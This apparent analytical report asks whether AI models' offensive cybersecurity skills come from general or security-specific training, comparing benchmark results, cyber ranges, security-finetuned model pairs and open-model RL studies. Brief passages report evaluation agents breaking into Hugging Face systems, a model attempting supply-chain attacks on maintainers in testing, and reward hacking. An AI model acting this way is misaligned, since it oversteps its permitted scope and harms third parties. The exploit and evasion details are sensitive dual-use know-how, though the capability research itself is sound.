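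If the testimony is right, general training produced a very large gain. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's earlier model, had found a set of flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic also runs its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and grades the worst crash on a five-tier scale. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes on the two lowest tiers and one on the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 on the two lowest tiers and reached the fifth tier, full control of the program, on ten fully patched programs.

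Crashes roughly doubled, while working exploits went from almost none to many. If security depends on specialist knowledge, as some argue, general training should improve PoCs more than exploits. The result is evidence against that argument only if the knowledge did not come from pretraining.

### Attacks on simulated networks

Outside tests confirm that the skill is real. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026), Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Each attempt could use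 up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still rising at that limit.

AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Comparing two versions of one model is cleaner than comparing generations, but AISI does not say what changed between them. Ten attempts are also very few, and two equally good versions would differ on The Last Ones by at least as much as these two did about 37% of the time.

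Nobody was defending either range, and the models were not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms, which made both ranges easier. AISI intended its next range, Zero Energy, to be much harder, and built it over five months with the American security company SpecterOps. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

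Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive research. It has separate corporate, management and research networks, signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software on each machine that watches for attacks. AISI planted no route through it. The models started on an attacker's machine with no login credentials and had to recover the password hash of the research network's built-in administrator account. (A hash is a scrambled form of a password. On Windows, an attacker can often use it in place of the password itself.)

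OpenAI's general models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved the cybersecurity simulation Zero Energy, AISI announced on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished (an infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short), and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, never succeeded. Eleven successes in 11 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 76%, but luck can't plausibly explain the difference between the generations.

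The newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was also faster and cheaper. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

The way the models succeeded is probably better evidence for transfer than their success itself. AISI observed them forming hypotheses about the hardened services, designing experiments to test them, combining what they learned on different machines, and building or repairing their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour on any of its earlier ranges. The behaviour looks like general research skill applied to a network, as we would expect if Anthropic's explanation is right. But a model that had practised security research for months might behave the same way.

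A fault in the router made Zero Energy easier than AISI intended. It let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected servers without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI also simplified the range by design. There was no security team, human or automated, to respond to what the monitoring software detected. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no real users, no cloud services and none of the forgotten old equipment found in real companies.

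All this limits what we can conclude from the result about real networks, but it doesn't explain the gap between Sol and the Astra models, assuming Sol faced the same set-up. Refusals probably don't explain the gap either, because AISI tested all three models with their cyber safeguards disabled.

### Flaws too new to remember

Irregular, a company that tests AI models on offensive security, gave Sol and Astra 226 challenges from its FrontierCyber suite, which uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Each challenge has an objective that a program can verify, but no planted flaw and no known path to the objective. Some require the model to find a new vulnerability, so remembering published solutions is of limited use. Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Sol solved 34 challenges (15%) and Astra solved 86 (38%).

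| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did no better on the easy challenges than on the hard ones, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. So the difficulty labels, which Irregular assigned in advance, do not match how hard the challenges were for the models. The overall gain doesn't depend on the labels.

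Some of Astra's solutions were new discoveries. It found a memory error in a widely used open-source database and exploited it to run code on the server. On an up-to-date phone, it found a way for an app with read-only access to text messages to change or delete them. It also gained control of a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox for that challenge, so a real attack would have needed a second exploit. Irregular did this work with OpenAI, so its tests were less independent than AISI's.

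OpenAI's own evidence addresses contamination more directly. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, against 78.5% for Sol, but the 41 flaws in that test were old enough that the training data may have included discussions of them. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026 (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The score is the rate at which a model succeeds in running arbitrary code.

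OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores on the new set of 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for Sol, a sevenfold difference. According to a footnote, the benchmark's 300-turn limit held Sol back, and Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Comparing Astra's 39.0% with that 11.5% is fairer, and puts Astra 27.5 percentage points ahead, with slightly more than three times Sol's score.

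Both models did far worse on the new flaws than on the old ones. Some of the drop may be due to contamination, meaning that the models had seen the old flaws in training, but nobody can say how much because the two sets also differ in other ways. The original ExploitBench uses flaws that experts know or strongly suspect to be exploitable, whereas OpenAI warns that some of the new ones may not permit code execution at all under the test conditions. The original also gives credit for intermediate capabilities.

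The size of the gain is also uncertain because it is based on only 20 flaws. If attempts on the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together, the gain's standard error could be as much as 13 points. Still, Astra's advantage remained on flaws that neither model is likely to have read about, so memorised solutions can't be the main reason for it.

That leaves security training as a possible explanation. A model that had practised on hundreds of older V8 flaws would also do well on new ones, because the engine and its defences change only gradually, but that would be transfer within security. Testing on recent flaws rules out the possibility that the model had seen the answers, but it doesn't show whether the model had practised on similar problems.

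### The sceptics' case

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, sceptics suspected the company of exaggerating. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many security tests, and that GPT-5.5's release had caused no catastrophe. On AISI's expert-level CTF puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to gentic.news, a news aggregator. If the sceptics were right, there would be a smaller jump in ability to attribute to general training.

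*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits.

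It gives two reasons why the models had looked equal. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. Both models also scored near the maximum on several of the older tests, so those tests could not show a real difference. Newer tests that left more room for higher scores, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, did show one.

Epoch AI considered the sceptics more persuasive on finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May, just after some companies began using Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. The security startup AISLE claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased.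 In curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and reported four false ones. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the tools he already had.

Part of the evidence therefore fits the prediction that skill at reading code carries over to finding flaws. General models seem to have been good at finding flaws before Mythos Preview, which left less room for improvement. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview improved more at judging which flaws were serious and at avoiding false alarms than at finding flaws, and it raised fewer false alarms partly because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

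### What developers disclose about training

These results would be strong evidence that general training carries over to security if the models had trained on no security tasks, but their developers have not said that. OpenAI credits Astra's abilities to pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (training a model to act as people intend), and mentions targeted training for professional environments. It does not say whether the reinforcement learning included exploits, CTF puzzles or cyber ranges. It gives much more detail about safety training, which taught Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests and stay within scope. That training affects what Astra will do, but doesn't explain how it learned to write exploits.

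When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it described the model as the first it had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities. OpenAI has not said that the later models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra received the same training, but it would have had little reason to drop it. The rise from Sol to Astra is therefore poor evidence of what general training does by itself. Anthropic's statement about Mythos Preview is better evidence, because Anthropic at least denies a deliberate effort.

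In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face while running ExploitGym as an evaluation. The incident shows that OpenAI tests models on security tasks, but not whether it trains them on such tasks.

The missing information matters little to an organisation that can buy access to the next commercial model. It gets the model's security skills however they were produced, provided that the developer lets it use them. (The version of Astra that OpenAI released to the public refuses to write PoCs.) The information matters much more to a team that plans to train an open model on mathematics and programming and hopes that security skills will follow, because the commercial models' training may also have included security tasks.

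### Comparing the pace of security with the pace of everything else

The rate at which security scores rise is indirect evidence of what the training contained. If security skills come from general training, security scores should rise about as fast as scores on other tests. If they rise much faster, the developer might have added security training without disclosing it.

AISI measures the pace of progress with a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured in the time a human expert would need. At a success rate of 80%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes on AISI's security tasks. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the security horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Data from METR, a non-profit that runs similar tests on software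 tasks, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period.

Security and software skills are improving at nearly the same speed, so they probably have a common cause, and general training is the obvious candidate. But the match is loose. Human experts timed only a little over a third of AISI's tasks, and the rest rely on estimates. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then rose well above the security trend. AISI can't measure how far above, because the models solved nearly all of its longest tasks, which would take an expert up to 12 hours. Mythos Preview also shortened METR's doubling time for software, but only to 4.0 months.

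The step from Sol to Astra looks more suspicious. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of many subjects, rose only from 60.9 to 61.2 in OpenAI's launch table, while the number of FrontierCyber challenges solved rose by a factor of two and a half. DeepSWE, which tests programming new features, rose only from 72.7% to 74.1%. Undisclosed security training would produce this pattern, but so could a threshold effect or the scale used to score the tests.

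A threshold effect arises when a task has many steps and all of them must succeed. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, like The Last Ones, and a model has the same independent chance of getting each one right. At 93% per step, it completes the attack 0.93³² = 10% of the time. At 97%, it completes it 38% of the time. A modest improvement in general reliability nearly quadruples the completion rate, without any new knowledge of security. The effect will usually be weaker in practice, because real steps are not independent and a model can often recover from a mistake.

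Anthropic's researchers describe something similar in exploitation. Their main worry about Mythos Preview was that it could both turn flaws into primitives (partial capabilities, such as writing to a chosen place in memory) and combine these into complete attacks, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). A model that can build primitives but not combine them scores close to zero on a pass-or-fail test.

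The scale of the test can exaggerate differences as well. A common statistical model of testing relates the chance of success p to a model's ability a and a task's difficulty d:

p = 1/(1 + e^−(a − d))

Under this formula, one extra unit of ability raises a score of 5% to 12.5%, a score of 50% to 73%, and a score of 95% to 98%. The same improvement therefore looks large in the middle of the scale and small near either end. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), avoid this problem because each extra unit of ability multiplies them by about 2.7, whatever the starting score. The table applies this to OpenAI's results, using 11.5% as Sol's score on the recent flaws.

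| Test | Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Security (analysing compiled programs) | 55.9% | 88.0% | 5.8 |
| ExploitBench, recent flaws | Security | 11.5% | 39.0% | 4.9 |
| ExploitGym | Security | 30.3% | 42.4% | 1.7 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Security | 79.1% | 85.4% | 1.5 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% | 8.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Science | 22.4% | 64.6% | 6.3 |
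| AutomationBench | Professional work | 18.1% | 41.4% | 3.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work | 37.3% | 57.9% | 2.3 |
| DeepSWE | Programming | 72.7% | 74.1% | 1.1 |

Security tests do not stand out on this measure. Their factors range from 1.5 to 5.8, compared with 1.1 to 8.3 for the other tests. Astra made similar gains in science and office automation that barely showed up in the Intelligence Index, so the index was a poor baseline for this pair of models. The factors are rough because tests differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones, and because solving one more problem changes the odds a lot when a score is close to 100%.

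The table is also some evidence against the simplest argument for transfer, that security work is mostly programming, because DeepSWE scores barely moved while exploitation scores rose sharply. If general training was responsible, it more likely helped by improving long work with tools, which the science and office tests also require. But OpenAI says it did targeted training for professional work, so the gain on AutomationBench may not have come from general training either.

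Results on Irregular's shorter tests, which it calls Atomic Challenges, are weak evidence of specialised training. From Sol to Astra, the success rate rose from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks, but only from 51% to 52% in evasion (avoiding detection). Better planning and greater persistence ought to have improved evasion too. Training on exploits and network attacks but not on evasion would explain the difference. So would a lack of feedback, because a model gets an error message when its exploit fails but often no signal when it trips an alarm.

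## What extra security training adds to the same model

In 2026, OpenAI trained security versions of three of its general models. It released GPT-5.5-Cyber in full in June, GPT-5.6-Cyber in August and GPT-6 Cyber in November. Each shares its pretraining with the general model it came from, whereas pretraining usually differs between generations. These pairs are probably the closest thing to a controlled experiment on frontier models that outsiders can see.

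OpenAI built them as products, though, and changed two things in each. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that GPT-5.6-Cyber is GPT-5.6 Sol trained further to do better at specialised tasks, such as finding unknown flaws and developing chains of exploits, and to refuse less. OpenAI offers it through Daybreak, a programme for defenders whose identity and purpose the company has checked. Customers on the Daybreak Blue tier use general models such as Sol without the separate safeguards that normally screen security requests, while those on the Daybreak Red tier use the security-trained models.

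### The scores

The scores for the GPT-5.5 pair come from OpenAI's June announcement, *Daybreak* (2026). ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) gives the scores for GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, and both web-testing scores. OpenAI published the ExploitGym scores for Sol and Astra when it launched Astra in September.

| General model | Security-trained model | Test | General | Security-trained | Gain in points |
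|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | CyberGym | 81.8% | 85.6% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | ExploitGym (June) | 25.95% | 39.5% | 13.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | SEC-bench Pro | 63.1% | 69.8% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6-Cyber | ExploitGym (September, November) | 30.3% | 32.1% | 1.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Cyber | ExploitGym (September, November) | 42.4% | 48.5% | 6.1 |
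| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Cyber | Web penetration testing | 32.0% | 40.3% | 8.3 |

GPT-5.5-Cyber gained most on ExploitGym, where GPT-5.5 had more room to improve. Comparing the odds of success corrects for this, and they still rose most on ExploitGym, by a factor of 1.9, compared with 1.3 on CyberGym and 1.4 on SEC-bench Pro. Only ExploitGym requires a working exploit, so this is what we would expect if the specialist-knowledge argument is right.

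The later gains on ExploitGym are smaller. If OpenAI ran each of the 898 tasks once, the standard error of each difference is a little over 2 points. In that case, GPT-6 Cyber's 6.1-point gain over Astra is unlikely to be due to chance, but GPT-5.6-Cyber's 1.8-point gain over Sol easily could be.

The web-testing score is recall, the share of the test applications' flaws that the model found. Recall does not count false alarms, so the 8.3-point gain may not make GPT-6 Cyber more useful to the people who check its findings.

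### Where the specialist did worse

In August, OpenAI compared GPT-5.6-Cyber with Sol on four performance tests, and GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower on two. One was an internal test called Vulnerability Discovery and Report Writing, in which an agent is given a software project with a known vulnerability and told in general terms to find flaws. The agent earns points for severe and actionable findings, a working proof of concept and a good report. OpenAI believes GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. The security training may therefore have made the model worse at explaining what it found, which maintainers with many reports to review would notice.

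GPT-5.6-Cyber won on a rather similar test. The models received the current release of an open-source project and had to write proof-of-concept exploits with the greatest possible impact, along with a technical account of each flaw. Their scores depended on how severe the flaws were, how accurately they rated that severity, and how good the write-up was. OpenAI attributes the win to specialised training. That may be right, but a general model may also decline to write the most damaging exploit possible, which would lower its score.

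GPT-5.6-Cyber's other loss to Sol was on ExploitBench, the set of V8 exploitation tasks. With the standard limit of 300 turns, Sol scored higher and used fewer tokens to solve the tasks. When OpenAI doubled the limit to 600 turns, the gap narrowed but didn't close, so GPT-5.6-Cyber lost partly because it ran out of turns.

GPT-5.6-Cyber scored slightly higher than Sol on ExploitGym but lower on ExploitBench. OpenAI says ExploitBench is harder because more of V8's defences stay on, including its sandbox, and the agent gets less information about the flaw. A model that had become better at exploitation in general should have done well on both tests, so these results suggest that gains from security training can fail to carry over even between two tests of the same skill.

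In its assessment of whether GPT-5.6-Cyber was too dangerous to release, OpenAI wrote that the model had improved on "some specialized cyber tasks that we directly trained for", but not by enough to reach the highest risk category.

### How much of the gain is willingness

GPT-5.6-Cyber and Sol differ most in which requests they refuse. OpenAI measured how often its models respond to advanced requests, such as developing an exploit chain, bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine.

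| Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, normal safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

One request was for a tool that bypasses the password prompts of Keychain, where Apple computers store credentials, and decrypts cookies from the Chrome browser. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. The test measures whether a model will respond and doesn't show whether the tool would work, so a rise from 1.5% to 95.0% could occur without any gain in skill.

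Switching off the outside safeguards raised Sol's completion rate by only half a point (first two rows), so almost all the refusals came from the model's own training. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI ran Astra on ExploitGym and ExploitBench without production safeguards. That stops outside filters from lowering the score, but Astra could still have refused some tasks.

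Refusals must be much rarer on the benchmarks than on these requests, since a model that declined 98% of ExploitGym could not have solved 30% of it. We can work out how many refusals it would take to account for each gain. Suppose the two models in a pair are equally skilled, the general model refuses a share r of the tasks, and the specialist refuses none. If the refused tasks are no harder than the others:

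general score = (1 − r) × specialist score, so r = 1 − (general score ÷ specialist score)

For refusals alone to explain the June ExploitGym gain, GPT-5.5 would have had to refuse about a third of the test (r = 1 − 25.95/39.5 = 34%). That is possible, but a company would likely notice so many refusals in its own results, so at least part of this gain is probably skill. Much lower refusal rates would explain the other gains: 4% on CyberGym, 10% on SEC-bench Pro, and on ExploitGym 6% for Sol and 13% for Astra. Without a count of refusals, we can't rule out that they account for all of those gains.

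ETV Bharat reports that on RemoteExploitBench, another of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks and Astra, with Daybreak Blue access, refused all of them. GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, so the test probably has 20. A customer who needs such work done has good reason to prefer GPT-6 Cyber, but the scores don't show which model is better at it, because Astra refused every task.

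The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) quotes OpenAI as claiming that, in its newest pair, GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most security tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request". This is the best evidence in the three pairs that security training added skill as well as willingness. But it is the developer's claim about its own product, and Astra may do as well or better on some tasks. An outside test on fresh targets, with refusals counted separately, would be stronger evidence.

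OpenAI also already has a control that would isolate the effect of extra security training on GPT-5.5. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* introduced the first GPT-5.5-Cyber in May. OpenAI later called that preview "permissive-only", meaning that it mainly refused less. The June version added skill training. Comparing GPT-5.5 with the preview would measure the effect of fewer refusals, and comparing the preview with the June version would measure the effect of the skill training. The June announcement compares only GPT-5.5 with the June version, which combines the two effects.

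### Longer attempts and a changed test

GPT-5.6-Cyber also used more tokens than Sol when OpenAI ran each model at its highest publicly available reasoning level. The longer reasoning probably raised its ExploitGym score. When OpenAI introduced Sol and the other two models of its generation, Terra and Luna, it reported that all three improved on ExploitGym when they reasoned for longer. Anyone who lets Sol reason for longer may therefore get some of GPT-5.6-Cyber's gain.

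OpenAI's preview system card for GPT-5.6 plots scores against reasoning effort instead of giving a single number. Plotting scores against tokens used, for both the general model and the security specialist, would show whether security training improves results for the same number of tokens or just leads the model to use more of them.

Comparing results from different announcements is riskier still. In August, OpenAI moved ExploitGym to its own new implementation, with isolated environments and strict monitoring for misbehaviour. When it tested GPT-5.5-Cyber and its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, on that implementation the same month, the newer model did better. Yet the November figure for GPT-5.6-Cyber, 32.1%, is 7 points lower than the 39.5% that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored in June, before the move. The change of implementation, or of some other setting, must therefore have lowered scores by more than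 7 points.

So we can't tell whether security training has become less useful since June, when it added 13.6 points on ExploitGym, because the test has changed too much. The two later ExploitGym gains have the same problem to a smaller degree, because each general score dates from September and each specialist score from November. Both dates fall after the move to the new implementation, but OpenAI warns in its GPT-5.6 preview card that comparison values for its older models come from recent snapshots and can differ slightly from values published earlier. A 2-point difference would erase GPT-5.6-Cyber's lead over Sol.

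### Specialisation compared with a new general model

Someone deciding whether to train a specialist or wait for the next general model can compare the gain from security training with the gain from one general generation to the next. The table below shows both for the three tests where they are available. The CyberGym scores are from a single comparison that The Decoder published, which includes GPT-5.4 at 79.0%.

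| Test | Gain from one general generation | Gain from security training |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 2.8 points (GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5) | 3.8 points (GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.5-Cyber) |
| ExploitGym, after August | 12.1 points (Sol to Astra) | 1.8 points (Sol to GPT-5.6-Cyber); 6.1 points (Astra to GPT-6 Cyber) |
| ExploitBench | 21.5 points (Sol to Astra) | Negative at 300 turns (Sol to GPT-5.6-Cyber) |

Security training raised CyberGym scores slightly more than a new model generation did, but it helped much less than a new generation on the two exploitation tests. Astra, a general model, scored 10 points higher on ExploitGym than GPT-5.6-Cyber, a security specialist less than a month older. Similarly, Sol had earlier beaten GPT-5.5-Cyber on Vulnerability Discovery and Report Writing.

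The step from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 was probably also smaller than the step from Sol to Astra, so "one generation" is not a fixed amount of progress. GPT-5.5 scored so close to the maximum on CyberGym that neither kind of training could raise the score much.

GPT-6 Cyber may have lost its lead even faster. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) twelve days after announcing GPT-6 Cyber. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card as calling Astra and Sol, both general models, "the most capable models we've released for cybersecurity tasks". Taken literally, this puts them above GPT-6 Cyber, but OpenAI had given GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers and may not have counted that as a release.

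This doesn't make general training the better investment. Training a new generation of model presumably costs far more than training a specialist, and OpenAI may have trained Astra on some of the security tasks it had built for GPT-5.6-Cyber. If so, part of the general model's gain came from security training.

### Discoveries without a comparison

OpenAI's researchers also used the security-trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two serious, previously unknown vulnerabilities in V8. In the first, V8's compiler left out a safety check when converting values to integers, so a program could get an unexpectedly large number and use it to read or overwrite memory beyond the end of an array. The second let an attacker escape V8's sandbox. GPT-5.6-Cyber can evidently do the kind of work that ExploitBench tests, despite its lower score there. But OpenAI doesn't report running the same search with Sol, so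 these discoveries aren't evidence that the extra security training was necessary.

The same difficulty applies to the 81 serious Firefox flaws reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). This result is more impressive because Mozilla had already used several generations of frontier models to harden the browser. But a more thorough search and Astra's underlying abilities could each explain some of the difference.

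The available Linux kernel comparison does not isolate the effect of security training. GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for Sol on the same testing system. However, the two models differ by a general generation as well as a round of security training, and Sol may have refused some of the work. Astra's result on the same system would help to separate these effects.

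Customers' testimony is even harder to interpret. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of SpecterOps, which helped AISI build Zero Energy, says GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of occasional effort. He is comparing it with earlier models in general, and he partly credits fewer refusals for the improvement.

### The starting point and the price

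The pairs measure what security training adds to a model that may already have had a good deal of it. If the general models inherited the vulnerability training that OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex, the specialists' extra training probably added less than that earlier training did. A team that starts from an open model with no security training could see a larger gain, or a smaller one if its model succeeds too rarely on security tasks to earn any reward.

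The pairs also don't show which method produced the gains. OpenAI didn't specify in its June and August announcements whether the extra training was reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning on expert work, or both. The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI worked to reduce reward hacking in GPT-6 Cyber, which suggests that reinforcement learning played some part. The pairs are therefore good evidence that further training on security tasks can improve a strong model at those tasks, but weaker evidence that advances in reinforcement learning carry over to security work.

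OpenAI has not published the cost of training any of the three specialists, so nobody can calculate a transfer ratio. The $1.2 million that The Vanguard USA mentions, citing TechCrunch, paid for the Linux search, not for training. The 12.1-point difference between Sol and Astra is 6.7 times the 1.8-point difference between Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber, but Astra is a new model that probably cost many times more than the extra training of Sol. The 6.7 is therefore not a transfer ratio or overwhelming support for general training.

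The cost of GPT-6 Cyber's security training is missing, and it could reverse the practical conclusion. On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Cyber gained about half as much over Astra as Astra had gained over Sol. If the security training cost a hundredth as much as building Astra, it gave far more improvement per dollar on this test than general training did. If it cost half as much, the two gave about the same improvement per dollar, and general training also improved the model at other tasks.

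## Reinforcement learning on security tasks with open models

Researchers who work with open models usually publish their data, rewards and methods, which OpenAI has not done. Some also tested the same model before training, after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and after reinforcement learning, so their results can separate the effects of the two kinds of training. However, most of these models are small, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and most were trained on puzzles or staged exercises instead of real software.

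### What recorded attempts can teach

Reinforcement learning has to be compared with a less demanding alternative, training the model to copy successful attempts. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two open models, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-Coder, attempt 658 CTF puzzles from a teaching archive at Arizona State University. The models solved 274. The researchers kept at most two successful attempts per puzzle, 486 in all, and fine-tuned Qwen3 models on the complete records of those attempts, without using reinforcement learning.

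*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* tested its models on 323 puzzles from three other collections: InterCode-CTF (high-school level), NYU CTF Bench (university level) and Cybench (professional level). The score of the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, rose from 22.0% to 31.9%, a gain of 9.9 points. The abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives a gain of up to 11.6 points with the same final score, which would require a starting score of 20.3%. The full paper's results table gives 22.0%, so 9.9 is the safer figure.

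The gain was 17.6 percentage points on InterCode-CTF, 5.7 on NYU CTF Bench and 12.5 on Cybench, where it amounts to only five more tasks solved. The odds of success more than doubled on all three benchmarks, so the gain on NYU CTF Bench's university-level puzzles was small mostly because the model could solve so few of them to begin with.

In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), language models produce the training data by simulating whole attempts, including the computer's responses, so nobody has to build a working puzzle. Fine-tuning on 9,464 simulated attempts raised the same 32-billion-parameter model from 22.0% to 33.4%. That is only 1.5 points better than CTF-Dojo's result, which took about a twentieth as many examples. Still, the improvement is surprising, since some of the invented responses must be wrong. Perhaps the model mainly learned how to conduct an attempt, and relatively little about how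 particular systems behave.

Zhuo and colleagues also tested how much specialist knowledge matters. They found published write-ups for 150 of their 658 puzzles, removed the flags, and gave the write-ups to models as hints. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then solved 46.4% of all the puzzles, up from 36.2%, a gain of about 67 puzzles. Missing knowledge was evidently a common reason for failure. However, each write-up explained the exact puzzle the model was trying to solve, so it gave away much more than a general description of the technique would.

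### What reinforcement learning added

The clearest comparison of the two methods concerns Linux privilege escalation, in which an attacker with an ordinary account on a machine looks for a configuration mistake that gives access to root, the administrator's account. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 4B, which is small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. A program generated the training exercises from ten families of mistakes, such as a password left in a file or a scheduled script that any user can edit. It varied details such as user names, passwords and file locations, and left out the values used in the final test.

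A larger open model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, supplied 2,000 successful attempts for supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning followed, using a variant of GRPO with eight attempts per exercise. An attempt scored +1 if it reached root and −1 if it didn't. Successful attempts could also gain up to 0.1 for using less time, and each unusable command reduced the score by 0.05.

The final test had 12 scenarios, and each model attempted each one ten times. An attempt could last up to 20 rounds, where a round is one reply from the model plus the commands in it. The small model succeeded in 40.8% of attempts before training, 79.2% after SFT and 93.3% after reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.7, a general model from Anthropic, succeeded in every attempt. But with a limit of five rounds, it succeeded in 66.7%, compared with 78.3% for the trained small model.

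SFT added 38 percentage points to the success rate, and reinforcement learning added another 14, or 17 more successes in 120 runs. Eleven of those 17 came from two scenarios. In one, the fine-tuned model had tried too few passwords, and in the other it had often run out of rounds before finishing a multi-step attack. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model better at finishing attacks it already roughly knew, much as Mehta and colleagues found in programming. The evidence is also limited because most scenarios were solved nearly every time or hardly ever, which makes the effective sample size closer to 12 than 120.

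The quality of the recorded attempts mattered at least as much as reinforcement learning. On a separate set of generated exercises, fine-tuned models scored from 51.4% to 73.2%, depending on how Normann and colleagues prepared the records. The best records came from a teacher model that hadn't seen the solution, and they included its full reasoning. A team that compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on badly prepared records would overestimate what reinforcement learning adds.

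Reinforcement learning also stopped helping fairly early. The score on the separate exercises peaked at about 90%, then fell to between 75% and 87% by the end of the 1,000-step runs, depending on the reward. Success on the training exercises stayed high, which suggests the models were overfitting, or learning the particular exercises instead of the general skill. Normann and colleagues used the model from step 300.

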